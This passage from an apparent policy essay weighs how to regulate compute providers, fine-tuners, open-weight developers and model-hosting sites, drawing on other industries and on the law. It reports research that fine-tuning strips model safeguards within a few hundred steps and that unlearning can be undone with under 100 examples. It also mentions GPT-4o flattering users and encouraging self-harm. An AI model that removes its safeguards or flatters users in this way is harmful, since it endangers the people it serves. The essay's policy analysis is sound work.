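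Suppose the law did require checks, and each provider's check stopped 90% of dangerous customers. Those who were refused could try other providers. If the checks were independent, a dangerous customer who tried ten providers would have a 65% chance of getting past at least one check (1 − 0.9^10), and one who tried twenty would have an 88% chance.

Providers could share a list of people they had refused, so that one refusal counted everywhere. This would help against anyone who couldn't easily change identity, but it would also spread mistakes. A student whom one provider wrongly refused couldn't rent chips from any of them.

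Customers who keep looking will tend to end up with the least careful provider, which may well be a small one. A company like Lintasarta has fewer staff to check documents than Amazon does, and a single large customer may make up much more of its income. A legislature might want to exempt small providers because the checks have a high fixed cost. But an exempt provider would attract customers whom the others had refused, so the exemption would raise its risk. An exempt farm, by contrast, emits no more when the government taxes its neighbours.

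A shared checking service, or a lighter check for small jobs, might be a better way to spare small providers. A regulator could also work through the chip makers. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes laws that make companies police others by contract. The company reserves the right to inspect the businesses it deals with, and puts pressure on those that break the rules. Nvidia could agree to supply only providers that check their customers. Regulators would then supervise one company instead of hundreds of providers, some of them in countries with no AI law.

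That could work reasonably well for a provider that buys new chips every year, but it would have less effect on one that already has all it needs or can buy from a maker in another country. It would add nothing in a case like the one in Jakarta, where a Shanghai start-up legally used 2,300 banned chips. That customer's identity was known, so the rules themselves would have to specify which customers to refuse.

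### Three ways to deal with fine-tuners

Williams and colleagues set out three options for people who modify other developers' models.

A government could regulate fine-tuners directly. Officials could then act against anyone who made a model more dangerous, without waiting for the original developer to do so. Even a light duty, such as registration, would give them more information about who modifies models and why. The drawback is the cost of enforcing rules on thousands of small actors.

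A regulator could oversee the original developers instead of the fine-tuners, since the developers are fewer and richer. A developer might have to test how dangerous its model becomes after modification, leave a safety margin for improvements, or check who wants to fine-tune it. Many large developers say they already do some of this. But the regulator might then have no power over a fine-tuner who got round the safeguards. A company barred by law from training on certain dangerous data could also set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on that data.

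The remaining option is to pass no new rules and instead clarify how tort law applies or publish voluntary guidance. This is quick and costs fine-tuners little, but many of them would never read the guidance, and an injured person would still struggle to prove that a particular modification caused the harm.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments publish guidance at once and that any regulation of original developers require them to account for later modifications. They also recommend that officials monitor what fine-tuners do and regulate some of them if serious harm continues. The rule they sketch for fine-tuners would apply only if the original model was regulated. It would cover anyone who had knowingly altered the safeguards significantly, or who had another reason to think the modification might be too dangerous. That person would have to register and show either that the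 risk hadn't risen too far or that they had dealt with it.

This is a sensible way to exempt most fine-tuners. A hospital that adapts a model to its notes would usually have no obligations, while someone who deliberately removes safeguards from a leading model would be covered. The crime-fiction hobbyist who removed them by accident would probably be exempt, which seems fair, though the resulting model might be just as dangerous. Because the rule depends on what people know, it also gives them a reason not to test their models.

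### Lessons from medicines, aircraft and chemicals

Other industries also have to deal with people who alter or misuse a supplier's product. To sell a generic medicine in the United States, a company must show that the drug has the same active ingredient, strength and dosage form as the original. In the EU and Britain, the maker of an approved medicine can make minor changes by notifying the regulator, but needs prior approval for changes that could affect safety or quality.

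Aviation has a similar system. A company that designs fuel-saving wingtips for an existing aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, and must show that the whole aircraft is still safe with them. For a very large change, officials may require a new certificate, as they would for a new design.

Williams and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuner could likewise have to show that a modified model is as safe as the original, with more scrutiny for bigger changes. But the size of a change to an AI model is a poor guide to its danger, since removing safeguards takes very little training. Regulators of medicines and aircraft also have a tested original to compare with, because these products need approval before anyone can sell or fly them. American law doesn't require such approval before a developer releases a model.

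For chemicals, more of the duty falls on the supplier. Under EU law, a company that sells ammonium nitrate, which can be used to make bombs, must verify that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. This resembles a customer check by a developer that offers fine-tuning on its own computers. It is much less like publishing weights, because someone who has downloaded a model can keep copying it without returning to the developer, while a bomb-maker who runs out of ammonium nitrate has to buy more.

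The EU's food law may be easier to adapt to AI. Every food business must be able to name the supplier of each product and the businesses that bought it, so officials can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions. A fine-tuner could keep a similar record of the original model and the changes made to it. These records would help a regulator warn people about a flaw, and would also help when ten developers each add a little training in turn.

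### Can developers build safeguards that last?

If weights can't be recalled, the original developer's best chance to prevent misuse is before release. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

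Published models still don't resist alteration well. Casper and colleagues found that developers of new defences often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best fail after only several hundred training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). Even thousands of steps might take a few minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence ten times stronger would still stop few determined people.

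One common defence is unlearning, or training a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that attackers could reverse it by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples.

Filtering looks more promising. The developer leaves dangerous material out of the original training data. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training did and left the model with much less knowledge of biological threats. This effect lasted through thousands of steps of fine-tuning. But the filter also removed many harmless documents, and the model could still answer dangerous questions when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Filtering was ineffective in another test, on gpt-oss.

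Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for simple habits such as refusing a request. It may do little against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Biology is a field of science, and defences against biological threats improve slowly, so it is a good place to require filtering. The firm with a protein-design model is a harder case, because the biological data that make its model risky may also be what make it useful.

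A regulator could at least require developers to try to break their own safeguards before publishing a model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. They also suggest releasing a model in stages, starting with a small group, so that the developer can still cancel the wider release. Both duties would fall on a few large companies. But Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai could ignore an American or European rule, and fine-tuners would still have plenty of models.

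### Sites that host models

Large developers and hobbyists both use hosting sites. A site like Hugging Face has the model files, account names and download counts, and it can remove a model in minutes. But Casper and colleagues note that such sites can struggle to find the models that break the sites' own rules, because there are so many models and they differ so much.

By a rough estimate, the cost would probably be manageable. If Hugging Face had tested only models with at least 200 downloads in August 2025, it would have had about 880,000 to test. An automatic test that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models would have raised nearly 8,800 false alarms. Five people could review those in a year if each took an hour. Running the tests would cost more than the reviews, and a site would probably begin with the most popular and capable models.

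The law also has to avoid punishing sites for checking what they host. Zittrain recounts two American cases about defamatory messages that users posted online. In 1991 CompuServe escaped liability because a court believed that it had no way to screen what users uploaded. In 1995 another court treated a rival, Prodigy, as a publisher, largely because it did screen messages. Together, the decisions gave companies a good reason to stop screening. Congress overrode the second in 1996. A law that made hosting sites liable for every dangerous model they knew about would similarly discourage them from testing models. Requiring sites to run a specified test, and protecting those that run it properly from liability, would avoid much of that problem.

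If a site removes files strictly, its uploaders may move to another. In 2005 the music and film industries won a Supreme Court case against Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software. Zittrain writes that the victory had no practical effect on the spread of such software, because newer networks had no central service to sue or shut down. People can share model weights in the same way. Removing files stops casual users, but it doesn't stop determined ones reliably enough to meet Kraakman's condition.

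Zittrain expected regulators who lost control of the networks to turn to software developers and ask for programs that someone could alter or disable after installation. The nearest equivalent for AI is a model that runs only on particular secure hardware. Casper and colleagues think this could help in niche uses at best.

### What gatekeepers might do with their power

A supplier that is liable for harm its customers cause may refuse too many of them. Suppose a volunteer wants to adapt a model to a minority language, which would be worth $20,000 to the people who speak it. If the work has a one in a billion chance of leading to a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $1,000, so the work is worth doing. But if the model's developer earns $100 from the volunteer and is liable for the full $1,000, it will refuse. It could charge the volunteer $1,000 instead, though someone who gives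 the result away may be unable to pay that.

Williams and colleagues worry that developers might ban modification, or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove they had watched for misuse. Developers would be less tempted to refuse under a specific duty, such as checking identities and running a standard test, than under open-ended liability, because a developer that had done both would know it was safe to accept the volunteer.

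Suppliers can also use safety as an excuse to hurt rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing to AI developers and also build their own models. If the law told them to turn away risky customers, they could turn away competitors and say that the law required it. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that officials could abuse the same power to cut off companies that the governing party dislikes.

Van Loo warns that a badly designed scheme of this kind creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". When a government agency refuses a permit, the applicant can usually demand reasons and appeal, but a cloud company can often close an account without giving reasons or allowing an appeal. A law that makes private firms act as regulators could give their customers those rights. They would matter most to small customers such as hobbyists, who cannot negotiate with Amazon or build their own data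 centres as a large AI company can.
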